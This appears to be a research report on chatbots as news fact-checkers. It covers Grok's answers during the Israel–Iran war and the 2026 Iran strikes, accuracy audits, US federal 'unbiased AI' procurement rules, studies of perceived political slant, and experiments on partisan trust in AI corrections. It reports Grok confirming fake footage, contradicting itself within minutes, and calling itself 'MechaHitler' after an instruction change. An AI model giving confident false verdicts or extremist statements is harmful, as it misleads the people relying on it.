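During the first days of the Israel–Iran war in June 2025, an AI-generated video of a ruined airport drew more than 6.8 million views on X. Users asked Grok about it 353 times and got 312 answers. DFRLab found that 31% of the answers given before a Community Note appeared on the post wrongly confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Other answers placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Grok sometimes confirmed the damage and denied it within the same minute. Its answers improved after the note appeared, and it cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, but it still occasionally called the footage real.

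The inconsistency may matter more than the error rate if people want Grok to settle an argument. Two opponents could ask about the same video and each get an answer that supports their side. Either could also keep asking until Grok gave the answer they wanted, then post a screenshot.

Grok's record was mixed again after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. It spread misinformation about US strikes on Iran, according to Mantzarlis. He advises against relying on it for a single verdict on breaking news but thinks it may be right more often than wrong across many posts. In other cases Grok drew on Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking organization. It mentioned Factnameh three times the day before the attack, 147 times the day of the attack and 214 times the day after. By the ceasefire on April 8 the total was 560, in 17 languages, according to ASL19's *Fact-Checking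 in the Age of AI*.

Many of these answers concerned a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, which killed 160 children and five staff members. Some posts claimed that footage of the school came from old attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh confirmed that the key videos were real by tracing them to the school, and Grok repeated its findings to people who asked.

ASL19, which publishes Factnameh's work, counted only Grok replies that mentioned Factnameh. The count shows how quickly a chatbot can pass on a small organization's work, but not how often Grok was right. ASL19 also cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organizations blocked the programs that AI companies use to read websites, and another 22.6% didn't know whether they did. Blocking these programs may make it harder for chatbots to find the organizations' corrections.

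### Why the audits disagree

Published failure rates for chatbots in 2026 range from less than 16% to 90%. Besides NPR's test, several other audits are useful for seeing why:

- NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in the news.
- Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, did the same with ten pro-China claims in two languages.
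- ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) covers questions about US elections.
- Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by Forum AI, which asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news.

| Audit | Questions | Meaning of "failure" | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR, July 2026 | Foreign propaganda | Incomplete or missing debunk | About 25% |
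| NewsGuard, January 2026 | False claims in the news | Repeating the claim | More than 28% |
| Lin and Blachez, July 2026 | Pro-China claims, English | Repeating the claim | 24% |
| Lin and Blachez, July 2026 | Pro-China claims, Mandarin | Repeating the claim | 33% |
| ISD, September 2026 | US elections, English | Inaccurate answer | 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the second most accurate model; 39% for Muse Spark |
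| Bloomberg Government, May 2026 | US elections | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Bloomberg Government, May 2026 | US elections | A fault in accuracy, bias or sources | 90% |

The last two rows describe the same answers, so this study could lead to both a headline about chatbots failing 90% of the time and one about them getting the facts right in nearly two-thirds of answers.

The choice of claims makes almost as much difference. The chatbots Lin and Blachez tested repeated 15% of false claims about the West when asked in English, but 38% of false claims about Taiwan when asked in Mandarin, probably because Chinese state media supply much of the Mandarin material on Taiwanese politics. ISD found that every model also did worse in Spanish than in English. A chatbot's average score therefore hides large differences in the accuracy of the answers its users get.

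Breaking news lowers scores for much the same reason, since falsehoods often spread before reliable reports appear. PolitiFact's older claims don't pose this problem. Images add another difficulty that most text-based audits leave out, but they may get too much attention in accounts of Grok's mistakes. Only 5% of the answered requests in Wack and Warren's data were about whether an image or video was authentic, while 90% were about a stated claim. The share about images and video is presumably much higher during a war.

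Search can improve a model's accuracy by supplying information about last week's events that it would otherwise lack, but it may also lower accuracy by returning a pink slime site or a propaganda outlet. Results also depend on whether researchers test the app that people use or the model behind it, as the two sets of figures for Grok show.

Whether chatbots seem to be improving can depend on how non-answers are counted. NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. If the remaining answers all correctly debunked the claims, the share of correct answers also rose, from 51% to 65%.

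Among the questions that the chatbots did answer, the share of false replies rose from about 26% to 35%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that NewsGuard blamed the chatbots' abandoning caution, especially during breaking news. Whether the newer chatbots were better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with a refusal. A refusal may do little good for a reader who would otherwise have believed the false claim, but for a reader who had doubts, a confident wrong answer is clearly worse.

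NPR's and NewsGuard's tests also used only false stories, so a chatbot that called everything false would get a perfect score. That chatbot would be useless to someone wondering whether the footage from Minab was real. ChatGPT would have done well on such a test in 2023, even though it had trouble confirming true headlines.

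## How AI models became a subject of party conflict, 2025–2026

Auditors such as NewsGuard test whether chatbots get their facts right, but American politicians have argued more about which side the answers favour. In July 2025 President Trump made political neutrality a condition for selling LLMs to the federal government. Since then, researchers, newspapers and pollsters have tried to measure how far the models lean politically and who trusts them.

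### The charge of "woke AI" and the changes to Grok

Some early mistakes made the charge of "woke AI" easy to believe. In February 2024, when a user asked Google's Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweeted memes had done society more harm, it answered that it was up to each individual to decide, according to Andrew Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture*. The same month, Gemini drew Nazi soldiers as black because Google had tuned it to show people of many races.

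Musk promoted Grok as a "truth-seeking" alternative, but he criticized its answers too. In June 2025 Grok told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called this "objectively false", said Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. In early July xAI added an instruction telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI deleted posts and withdrew the instruction.

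Hall blames Grok's racist and antisemitic statements on hasty changes that Musk pushed through. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* attributes them to xAI's neglect of safety guidelines and to users who provoked the bot, and both explanations may be right.

### The executive order and the rules for federal buyers

Trump signed his order on July 23, about two weeks after the Hitler posts. Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," he said that day, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The official text, Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), allows agencies to buy only LLMs that meet two principles:

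- **Truth-seeking:** the model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality:** the model must not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

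A vendor can qualify for the broad exception at the end by disclosing the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) or similar documents. Taken literally, this would let the government buy an openly partisan model, even though the same principle requires neutrality. The order covers only federal purchases, but companies often sell the same underlying model to everyone, so a condition in federal contracts could also change the answers that ordinary users get.

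OMB, the White House budget office, set out the details in a December 2025 memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable-use policy, a document describing the model, user guides, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. They may also ask for the results of political bias tests, such as tests that use paired prompts on political topics. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reported that vendors would have to measure and disclose political bias, which overstates an optional request.

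The memo doesn't define how much bias is too much, and vendors run the tests themselves. Hickok (2026) criticised both this reliance on self-evaluation and the weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, has since softened the wording. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to its summer 2026 draft, partly over the "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The version it issued that autumn mostly drops the phrase, along with the ban on building in partisan judgments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their model answer factual questions accurately and objectively.

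The government can still test a model for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses, and it can suspend the model at any time. An official could therefore treat an accurate but unwelcome answer as bias.

The Pentagon stayed closer to the order. In a memo of October 20, 2026, it gave its buyers template contract language for enforcing both principles and described compliance with the White House directives as mandatory, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). A company selling the same model to the GSA and the Pentagon that month could have faced noticeably different terms.

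### Complaints from the left

QuitGPT, the best-known campaign on the left, began in early 2026 and urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Its reasons had little to do with ChatGPT's answers. One was that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had donated to a pro-Trump political group. The campaign grew after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon. Shortly before the deal, Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons.

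Other critics worry that owners or officials will tilt AI answers to the right. *AI's Political Architecture* warns that a mandate for unbiased AI could turn into government censorship. Grok is the usual example of an owner's influence. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* reports that, of seven chatbots given political quizzes, only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted.

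In a *Washington Post* test in June 2026, Grok 4.3 gave an exclusively right-leaning answer on transgender rights that matched Musk's public position. The Decoder infers that someone deliberately intervened. That is plausible, but an answer on one topic can't prove it, and on most topics Grok's answers still didn't resemble Musk's views.

### How Americans rate the answers

In the largest study of perceived slant, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 LLMs and showed the answers, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans. Participants made 180,126 evaluations, comparing answers head to head and judging their partisan slant, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

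*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of 30 political questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in models from all eight companies in the study, and Democrats saw one in models from seven of them. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's, followed by those of Musk's xAI. Google's and DeepSeek's models were, on average, statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

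The most persuasive evidence is that Democrats also saw a slant to the left. If people merely saw balanced answers as hostile to their own side, Democrats should have seen a slant to the right. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, so partisanship still played some role.

The researchers also instructed the models to be neutral. The new answers used more words such as "balance" and "complex", and readers found them less slanted and more trustworthy. Perceived slant fell most among Republicans. In general, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers they saw as unslanted higher in quality than answers that favoured their own side.

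When the team repeated the study with models released by late summer 2025, Grok had the strongest left-leaning slant of all. So whatever xAI changed that July, Americans didn't see Grok's answers to ordinary policy questions as conservative. (Grok's account on X may also have had different instructions from the model in the study.)

Grok did much better a few months later in Anthropic's own test, which used AI models as graders. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and GPT-5 scored 89%, according to eWeek's *Anthropic*. Anthropic evidently didn't rig the test to put itself first, but Hall found that LLMs' ratings of political bias often differ from those of real Americans, so a high score from an AI grader may not mean that people will see the answers as neutral.

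In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 Americans rate answers from newer AI models without knowing which model had written them. Participants first gave their own positions on issues such as abortion and gun control. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1, with people grouped by their position on the issue.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
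|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, told to present both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The gaps are modest. Even GPT-5.4's is only about half a step on the five-point rating scale, where one step, such as from "neutral" to "agree", is worth 0.25. Grok has the smallest gap of the defaults because liberals liked its answers less than GPT-5.4's, while conservatives liked them no more.

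Stray and colleagues account for this problem in their definition of neutrality. An answer qualifies only if no other answer would gain approval from one side without losing approval from the other. Among the answers that qualify, the most neutral is the one that both sides approve of most equally. Grok's default answers qualified on 5% of the 20 issues, while the two-sided answers qualified on 85%.

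Presenting both sides raised conservatives' approval of GPT-5.4 by 0.08 and lowered liberals' by only 0.03, leaving the two groups nearly equal. On abortion, however, conservatives approved of the two-sided answer far less than of one written from their own side. One participant, asked about school vouchers, objected that there were not two sides to consider.

### The Washington Post's test of six chatbots

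The *Post* classified each chatbot's answers by whether they gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. The Decoder reports these shares of answers with only left-leaning arguments:

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

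Gab, a right-wing social network, advertises Arya as a model built on Christian values and conservative principles, so Arya's 50% suggests that a developer can't easily remove the lean even if it wants to. The Fox News article *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds* (Wulfsohn, 2026) reported that ChatGPT had shown left-leaning bias 80% of the time.

That figure depends heavily on how the *Post* asked its questions. Its instructions limited answers to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level, which leaves little room for a second argument. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* describes a replication that removed these restrictions one after another:

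| Version of the test | GPT-5.5, only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8, only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| *Post*'s published result | 80% | 43.3% |
| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without "fringe" questions | 15.8% | 0% |

A question counted as fringe unless at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. For example, the *Post* had asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Many Republicans would also answer no, so a chatbot's "no" isn't evidence that it favours Democrats.

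Given the replication, 80% is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT gives one-sided answers in normal use. But the short answers are some evidence of a lean, because when GPT-5.5 had room for only one argument, it nearly always gave the left's argument.

A model can also mention both sides and still favour one. When the replication scored whole answers for overall leaning, excluding fringe questions, 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers were at least somewhat left of centre, but only 10.5% were solidly left. Of Claude Opus 4.8's answers, 81.1% were even-handed and 15.8% were centre-left. The graders were GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, so Hall's doubts about AI graders apply to these results too. Still, a critic who set out to correct the *Post* found that GPT-5.5 leaned left.

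### Slanted answers and false answers

An answer can lean left without containing a false statement. In the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba produced an answer calling for an end to the death penalty because it gives people no second chance. The answer didn't mention victims' families or possible deterrence, and readers saw it as left-leaning. A fact-checker couldn't rate "the death penalty should end" true or false. Whether executions deter murder is a factual question, and a model could answer it correctly whichever way its answers about the policy lean.

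Both large rating studies deliberately used questions about values, so they measured perceived slant and provide little evidence about whether a chatbot's verdicts are accurate. Hall and his co-authors planned to study questions with clear factual answers next. He suspects that some people will see bias even in a model's answers that are presented as just the facts.

Conservative critics still have a reasonable case. Nearly all the major models lean the same way, so switching chatbots does little to avoid the slant, which many Democrats see too. True arguments can mislead people when they are one-sided, and a model's political lean might influence close calls, such as whether to label a politician's claim "misleading". The replication's author also thinks developers' politics have a weak and mostly unintentional influence, since AI companies' staff are more liberal than the country. In another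 of the author's theories, training a model to avoid bigotry makes it wary of ordinary conservative views, because bigoted posts online often appear alongside praise for Trump. That would be an unfair bias if true, but none of these studies tested it.

Defenders reply that models learn to rely on scientific and institutional sources, whose conclusions on climate change or vaccines now sound liberal in American politics. Models also serve users in many countries where even conservatives generally accept public healthcare. The Republican position has also changed. Before Trump, most Republicans cited evidence that tariffs do harm, so a model that repeats that evidence may look more left-wing without having changed.

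These replies are fairly convincing for factual questions. They are much weaker for issues such as the death penalty or higher taxes on the wealthy, where expert consensus can't settle what people ought to value. These studies therefore give conservatives good evidence that many chatbots favour liberal positions on questions of value, but much less reason to reject a chatbot's verdict on whether an event happened.

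This distinction also matters for the federal rules, because their two principles can conflict. Gemini's answer about Hitler and Musk was absurd even though it was phrased neutrally. Telling a model to be neutral might make its answers about the death penalty fairer but its answers about vaccine safety less accurate. Grimmer thinks it is too early to design regulation, according to Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*. He expects companies to have their own reason to reduce perceived slant, since they want users to come back.

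### What the polls measure

People's trust in an AI company can differ from their trust in chatbots generally, in a named model or in a particular verdict, and not all of these kinds of trust are dividing by party. The same person can admire OpenAI as a business, distrust chatbots in general, like Grok and still reject one of Grok's answers.

The clearest partisan change is in how people see AI companies. Axios reports that in the 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of well-known brands, OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats. In 2024 the gap was 1 point. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok also widened. Anthropic's gap was just 1 point, despite its fight with the administration. Anthropic ranked 15th overall, and OpenAI ranked 68th.

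Republicans now rate OpenAI more favorably than Democrats do, despite complaints about "woke AI" and the 2025 study's finding that OpenAI's models had the strongest left-leaning slant. Something other than ChatGPT's answers must therefore explain much of the gap. Trump's support for the industry may reassure some Republicans. Democrats are also more likely to expect AI to harm their careers and wages (40%, compared with 32% of Republicans).

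Party makes much less difference to whether people trust AI in general for political information. In a June survey of 2,585 people, reported in The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), 57% had little or no trust in AI to provide accurate and unbiased information about politics and current events. About 39% of Republicans, 34% of Democrats and 28% of independents trusted it.

The Center Square's description of those people as trusting AI "a great deal" can't be quite right. If 57% had little or no trust and roughly 36% had a great deal, hardly anyone would be left for a middling answer, so the figures probably combine two levels of trust. The five-point gap between the parties is barely larger than chance could plausibly produce with groups of this size, and it is smaller than the differences by age and income, which were about ten points each.

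AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) reports that only 9% of adults said they would be extremely or very likely to consider something factual because an AI bot or agent had verified it. This was the lowest figure for any of the 12 reasons in the survey, which covered 1,036 adults from July 29 to August 10. Verification by scientists got 49%, and verification by the media got 17%. AP-NORC's published results don't break the AI questions down by party, so they can't confirm or contradict the small gap in the Center Square poll.

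When people want to check news about the midterm elections, 4% go to a chatbot first and 37% start with an internet search. The share using AI is probably higher, because search engines often put an AI summary above the links. Half of people were at least somewhat confident that information from AI is reliable and factual, up from 35% in 2024.

General trust could still divide quickly by party. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency changed parties, the share of people with at least moderate trust in federal agencies' information about the government fell by 30 percentage points among Democrats and rose by 22 among Republicans.

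Grok is the clearest case of a partisan split, since Renault and colleagues found that trust in it was highly polarised. A model's political reputation can also change without any change in its answers. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that telling readers ChatGPT was biased against their own party made both Democrats and Republicans more likely to see such a bias.

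Only 9% of respondents say they give much weight to AI verification. Yet in Renault and colleagues' experiment, LLM fact checks improved participants' beliefs, and responses split by party only when the fact checks carried Grok's name.

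## Experiments on party loyalty and AI corrections, 2025–2026

Several researchers have varied a chatbot's political reputation to test whether it affects what people believe after the chatbot corrects them. Their results seem to conflict. People who read that ChatGPT was biased against their party learned less from it, but chatbots that researchers had deliberately slanted towards one side persuaded the other side almost as well. Attributing a fact check to AI helped mainly among progressives in one study, but in another, AI labels worked better on Republicans than labels from professional fact-checkers.

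### A warning before the conversation

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison tested an out-party bias message, a notice telling people that a chatbot is slanted against their own party. They ran the experiment between December 17, 2025 and January 4, 2026 with 2,144 American participants. Each participant held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, or that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. Of the people the researchers first recruited, 93% held at least one of the six beliefs.

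Participants chose between the misconception and the economists' view, then rated their agreement with that choice from 0 to 4. They answered again after a three-round conversation in which GPT-4.1 argued for the economists' view. Anyone who switched to the economists' view scored 0 for agreement with the misconception.

People saw different screens before the conversation. The light message said that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other side. The sources it named were mainstream media, academic sources and progressive websites in the Republican version, and cable news, X and conservative websites in the Democratic one. The heavy message added details about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and they saw him pictured with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read about his $1 million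 gift to Trump's inaugural fund and saw him pictured with Trump. The details about Altman were true and both photographs were genuine, so a critic could use his record to turn either party against ChatGPT.

| Screen before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the misconception | Share of the control group's fall |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting screen (control) | 1.20 | 100% |
| General notice that AI can be biased | about 1.17 | 98% |
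| Light out-party bias message | 0.93 | 77% |
| Heavy out-party bias message | 0.86 | 72% |

The heavy message, which told people that ChatGPT favoured their opponents, cut persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The general notice that AI is fallible made almost no difference, so people were reacting to the claim of bias and not to a reminder that AI makes mistakes. That is a little discouraging for anyone who hopes a standard disclaimer will make people more careful.

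The heavy message reduced complete changes of mind more than it reduced the average change in belief. In the control group, 34.4% of people gave up the misconception entirely, compared with 22.1% after the heavy message, a drop of more than a third.

The surviving share is probably somewhat below 72%, because no group had an unrelated chat to show how far agreement would have fallen anyway. If 0.2 points of the fall in every group would have happened regardless, ChatGPT's real effect would have dropped from 1.00 to 0.66, so 66% of it would have survived.

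The loss was larger among Democrats, but the difference between the parties wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.40). Republicans in the control group were already more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against them, and the messages raised Democrats' suspicion to a similar level. DiGiuseppe and Robison also found no significant difference between strong and weak partisans, or between people who trusted AI more and less. They chose the sample size to detect a reduction of about a quarter between two whole groups, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the parties.

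People who read the heavy message wrote more to ChatGPT and argued with it more. To measure how much people argued, the researchers had GPT-5-mini read pairs of transcripts and pick the more argumentative participant. Each transcript appeared in about 30 comparisons, and a statistical model turned the results into scores. The researchers found little sign that the message made people lazy or dismissive.

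DiGiuseppe and Robison see the arguing as motivated reasoning, in which people defend their side against an opposing source. It could equally be ordinary caution, since people have good reason to question a source more closely when they learn it is slanted. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because ChatGPT always argued for the economists' view. Testing conversations in which it argued for a false claim would help. If the message also protected people from bad arguments, it would look much less harmful.

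The same message might do less damage to a fact check of a news story. One of the statements ChatGPT defended was that government deficits are a tool for managing the economy and "not necessarily a problem", and a source's politics are more relevant to a claim like that than to whether a photograph is genuine.

The message also made people less willing to use ChatGPT to challenge their opinions again (*d* = −0.20) and slightly reduced their trust in AI chatbots in general (*d* = −0.10).

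### Chatbots that really did lean left or right

In July 2026 He and colleagues reported two studies in which they varied the chatbot's political leaning. They built two fact-checkers on GPT-5.1, one that searched only left-leaning news outlets and one that searched only right-leaning ones, and instructed each to convey its side's principles. Both had to open with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable and cite at least three sources, including, if possible, one or two fact-checking organizations such as Snopes.

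The researchers listed example outlets for each bot, such as the *Guardian* and MSNBC for the left bot and Fox News and Breitbart for the right bot. They didn't tell participants which way the bots leaned, but most participants worked it out.

In the assigned-bot study, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight recent political headlines from 1 to 5. They then checked four of the headlines with each bot and rated their trust again. In the free-choice study, 293 people picked one bot and used it for all eight. The table shows the average change in trust.

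| Headline and verdict | Assigned bots | Chosen bot |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True, called unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False, called unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Correct verdicts moved trust by about a point, and whether the bot was congruent (on the reader's political side) or incongruent (on the opposite side) made little difference. He and colleagues report the sizes as Cliff's delta, which is 0 when neither of two sets of ratings tends to be higher and 1 when every rating in one set is higher than every rating in the other. When a bot correctly confirmed a true headline, the delta between trust before and after was 0.47, compared with 0.11 between congruent and incongruent bots. For false headlines, the bot's perceived politics had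 no detectable effect.

The exception was true headlines that were unwelcome to the reader. In the assigned-bot study, the researchers measured how far each reader stood from the bot and from the headline, in steps on a seven-point political scale. Their regression gives this estimate for true headlines:

effect of one more step between reader and bot = 0.099 − 0.051 × (steps between reader and headline)

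When a headline is four political steps from the reader, each step between the reader and the bot reduces the gain in trust by about 0.1 points. A bot four steps away would therefore produce a gain about 0.4 points smaller than a bot with the reader's own politics. That difference is nearly half the average gain from a correct confirmation.

The formula is linear, but the data don't fit a straight line neatly. When the researchers sorted bots into close, midrange and distant, the only significant difference on unwelcome headlines was between midrange and distant bots. The bots that readers saw as fairly moderate did best.

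Holding back in these cases can be reasonable. If a left-leaning bot confirms a story that flatters Democrats, a conservative knows that a biased bot would have done the same, so the verdict is weaker evidence than one that goes against the bot's own side.

The free-choice study found that the political slant of false headlines affected how much trust fell, though the direction of the effect is unclear. In the text, He and colleagues write that trust fell less when a false headline suited the reader's politics, but their positive coefficient implies that it fell less when the headline was politically distant from the reader.

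Neither study had anyone rate the headlines again without using a bot, so some of the change in ratings may have come from being asked twice. But that can't explain the main pattern, which is that trust in true headlines rose after a correct verdict and fell after a wrong one.

### How accurate a bot must be before it helps

The left bot correctly labelled 88% to 91% of true headlines and 90% to 91% of false ones, compared with 80% to 86% and 85% to 91% for the right bot.

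The bots' access to search didn't protect users from wrong answers. Nearly 96% of the bots' first answers included at least one citation, and users could ask unlimited follow-up questions. Yet when a bot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell about as much as a correct verdict would have raised it. Search may give a bot better evidence, but it can also make a wrong answer look well researched.

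The trust figures allow a rough estimate of how accurate a bot must be to do more good than harm. Suppose that it never answers "unverifiable", is equally accurate on true and false headlines, and checks the same number of each. Let *p* be the share of its verdicts that are correct. Using the averages from the assigned-bot study:

change in trust in true headlines = 0.93*p* − 0.96(1 − *p*)

change in trust in false headlines = −0.78*p* + 0.45(1 − *p*)

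The change in discernment is the first line minus the second, or 1.71*p* − 1.41(1 − *p*). It is zero when *p* is about 45% (1.41 ÷ 3.12). With the free-choice figures, the threshold is about 40%.

| Share of verdicts that are correct | Trust in true headlines | Trust in false headlines | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.20 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| 50% | −0.02 | −0.17 | +0.15 |
| 60% | +0.17 | −0.29 | +0.46 |
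| 75% | +0.46 | −0.47 | +0.93 |
| 90% | +0.74 | −0.66 | +1.40 |

The 50% row looks absurd because it implies that a bot giving random verdicts could help people. It arises because people partly resisted wrong verdicts on false headlines, perhaps because they already doubted the story or the bot's evidence was thin. The bots also made few mistakes, and the headlines they got wrong may not be typical. A bot that was wrong half the time would probably make different mistakes, and its users might stop listening to it.

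A better minimum for the bot's accuracy comes from true headlines alone, since most news is true. That minimum is 0.96 ÷ 1.89, or 51%. A bot that is right less often would lower people's trust in accurate news.

Even so, the calculation applies only to people who react as these participants did. Based on the assigned-bot figures, including those for unverifiable verdicts, ChatGPT's verdicts in the 2023 experiment would have raised discernment by about 0.3 points if people had reacted the same way, but discernment didn't improve.

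Passing the threshold on average is also a low standard. A bot that is right 90% of the time overall may still be right less than 51% of the time on stories that broke an hour ago, and its users would have no easy way to tell.

### Labels without arguments

A chatbot's answer gives readers reasons as well as a source. Some experiments remove most of the reasons and vary little except the checker's name.

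University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* describes two experiments by Guohou Shan, Sunil Wattal and Jason Thatcher. The experiments involved 370 social media users in the United States and Britain and used news from 2020 and 2022 on subjects such as vaccines, immigration and taxes. Participants saw mock posts from sources of high or low reputation, each with an AI fact check, a human fact check, or none.

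AI fact checks reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and often gave more weight to the reputation of the news source. The title of the university's article therefore overstates the result, since responding about equally to AI and human checks doesn't mean that AI checks fail on conservatives.

Shan (2024), in *Online Misinformation and Fact-Checking*, gives what appears to be an earlier account of the same experiments. Among progressives, the AI label's advantage was larger when the person posting the false news had a good reputation. Shan calls the studies quasi-experiments because researchers can randomly assign labels but not politics. The 370 participants were divided by country and politics, so a moderate preference among conservatives could easily have gone undetected. Most participants had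 probably never used a chatbot like ChatGPT, so "AI" may have meant something vaguer to them than it would now.

*AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement* (Hegemann, 2025) found a more favourable response on the right. Hegemann, a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, recruited 1,450 Republicans and excluded those who never engaged with a post, leaving 1,209 for analysis. The experiment used a simulated social media feed in which invented users endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. Some posts carried a label from AI, independent fact-checkers or Community Notes.

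People reacted to, reposted or commented on 57.5% of misleading posts that had no label. Labels lowered this by an average of 1.8 percentage points, a small effect. AI labels worked best, while labels from independent fact-checkers didn't reliably change behaviour. The labels also helped people tell true posts from false ones, so they didn't just make Republicans engage less with everything.

One weakness of the measure is that it counts a comment as engagement even if the comment attacks the post. The study shows that AI labels can work on Republicans, but because it included no Democrats, it can't show whether the labels work better on Republicans than on Democrats.

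Shan and colleagues found that conservatives treated AI and human checks alike, whereas Hegemann found that Republicans responded better to AI than to fact-checkers. Several differences could explain this. Many Republicans already distrust professional fact-checkers, so the label "independent fact-checker" may carry associations that "human" does not. Attitudes may also have changed over time. A 2020 study that Hegemann cites found that AI labels made Republicans more likely to share false information. People may also click on posts they don't believe, so studies of belief and engagement can have different results.

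In an experiment with 291 Americans, Penn State researchers found that people trusted AI and human fact-check labels equally but for different reasons. Participants thought AI was good at spotting suspicious features in the wording and humans were better at comparing evidence from several sources. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) showed 1,000 people AI-generated credibility scores for political news and reported that the scores moderated partisan bias more than signals such as likes and shares did.

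### Four different treatments

What each group of participants received helps reconcile these results. Readers who see only a label have little to judge except the source, so their existing opinion of AI matters a great deal. Conservatives in 2022 and Republicans in 2025 could reasonably react differently to the same "AI" label.

A full answer gives people evidence they can judge. The left and right bots also agreed more than their politics might suggest, because both were usually correct and tried to cite professional fact-checkers. A conservative using the left bot could see blue badges beside its left-leaning sources, but nobody told them that those sources made the answer unreliable.

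The out-party bias message came just before the conversation and gave people a reason to doubt the evidence they were about to read, which probably explains why they argued more. In He and colleagues' studies, by contrast, people had to infer the bot's slant from a list of outlets, and they might have considered those outlets partisan without thinking a particular verdict was wrong.

The two studies also tested different kinds of beliefs. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants all discussed something they already believed. He et al. showed people randomly selected headlines, many of which they had probably never seen, and asked how much they trusted them. People accept a verdict on an unfamiliar story more easily than they give up an opinion on trade or immigration. Differences in the claims may therefore explain the conflicting results as much as differences in the bots do.

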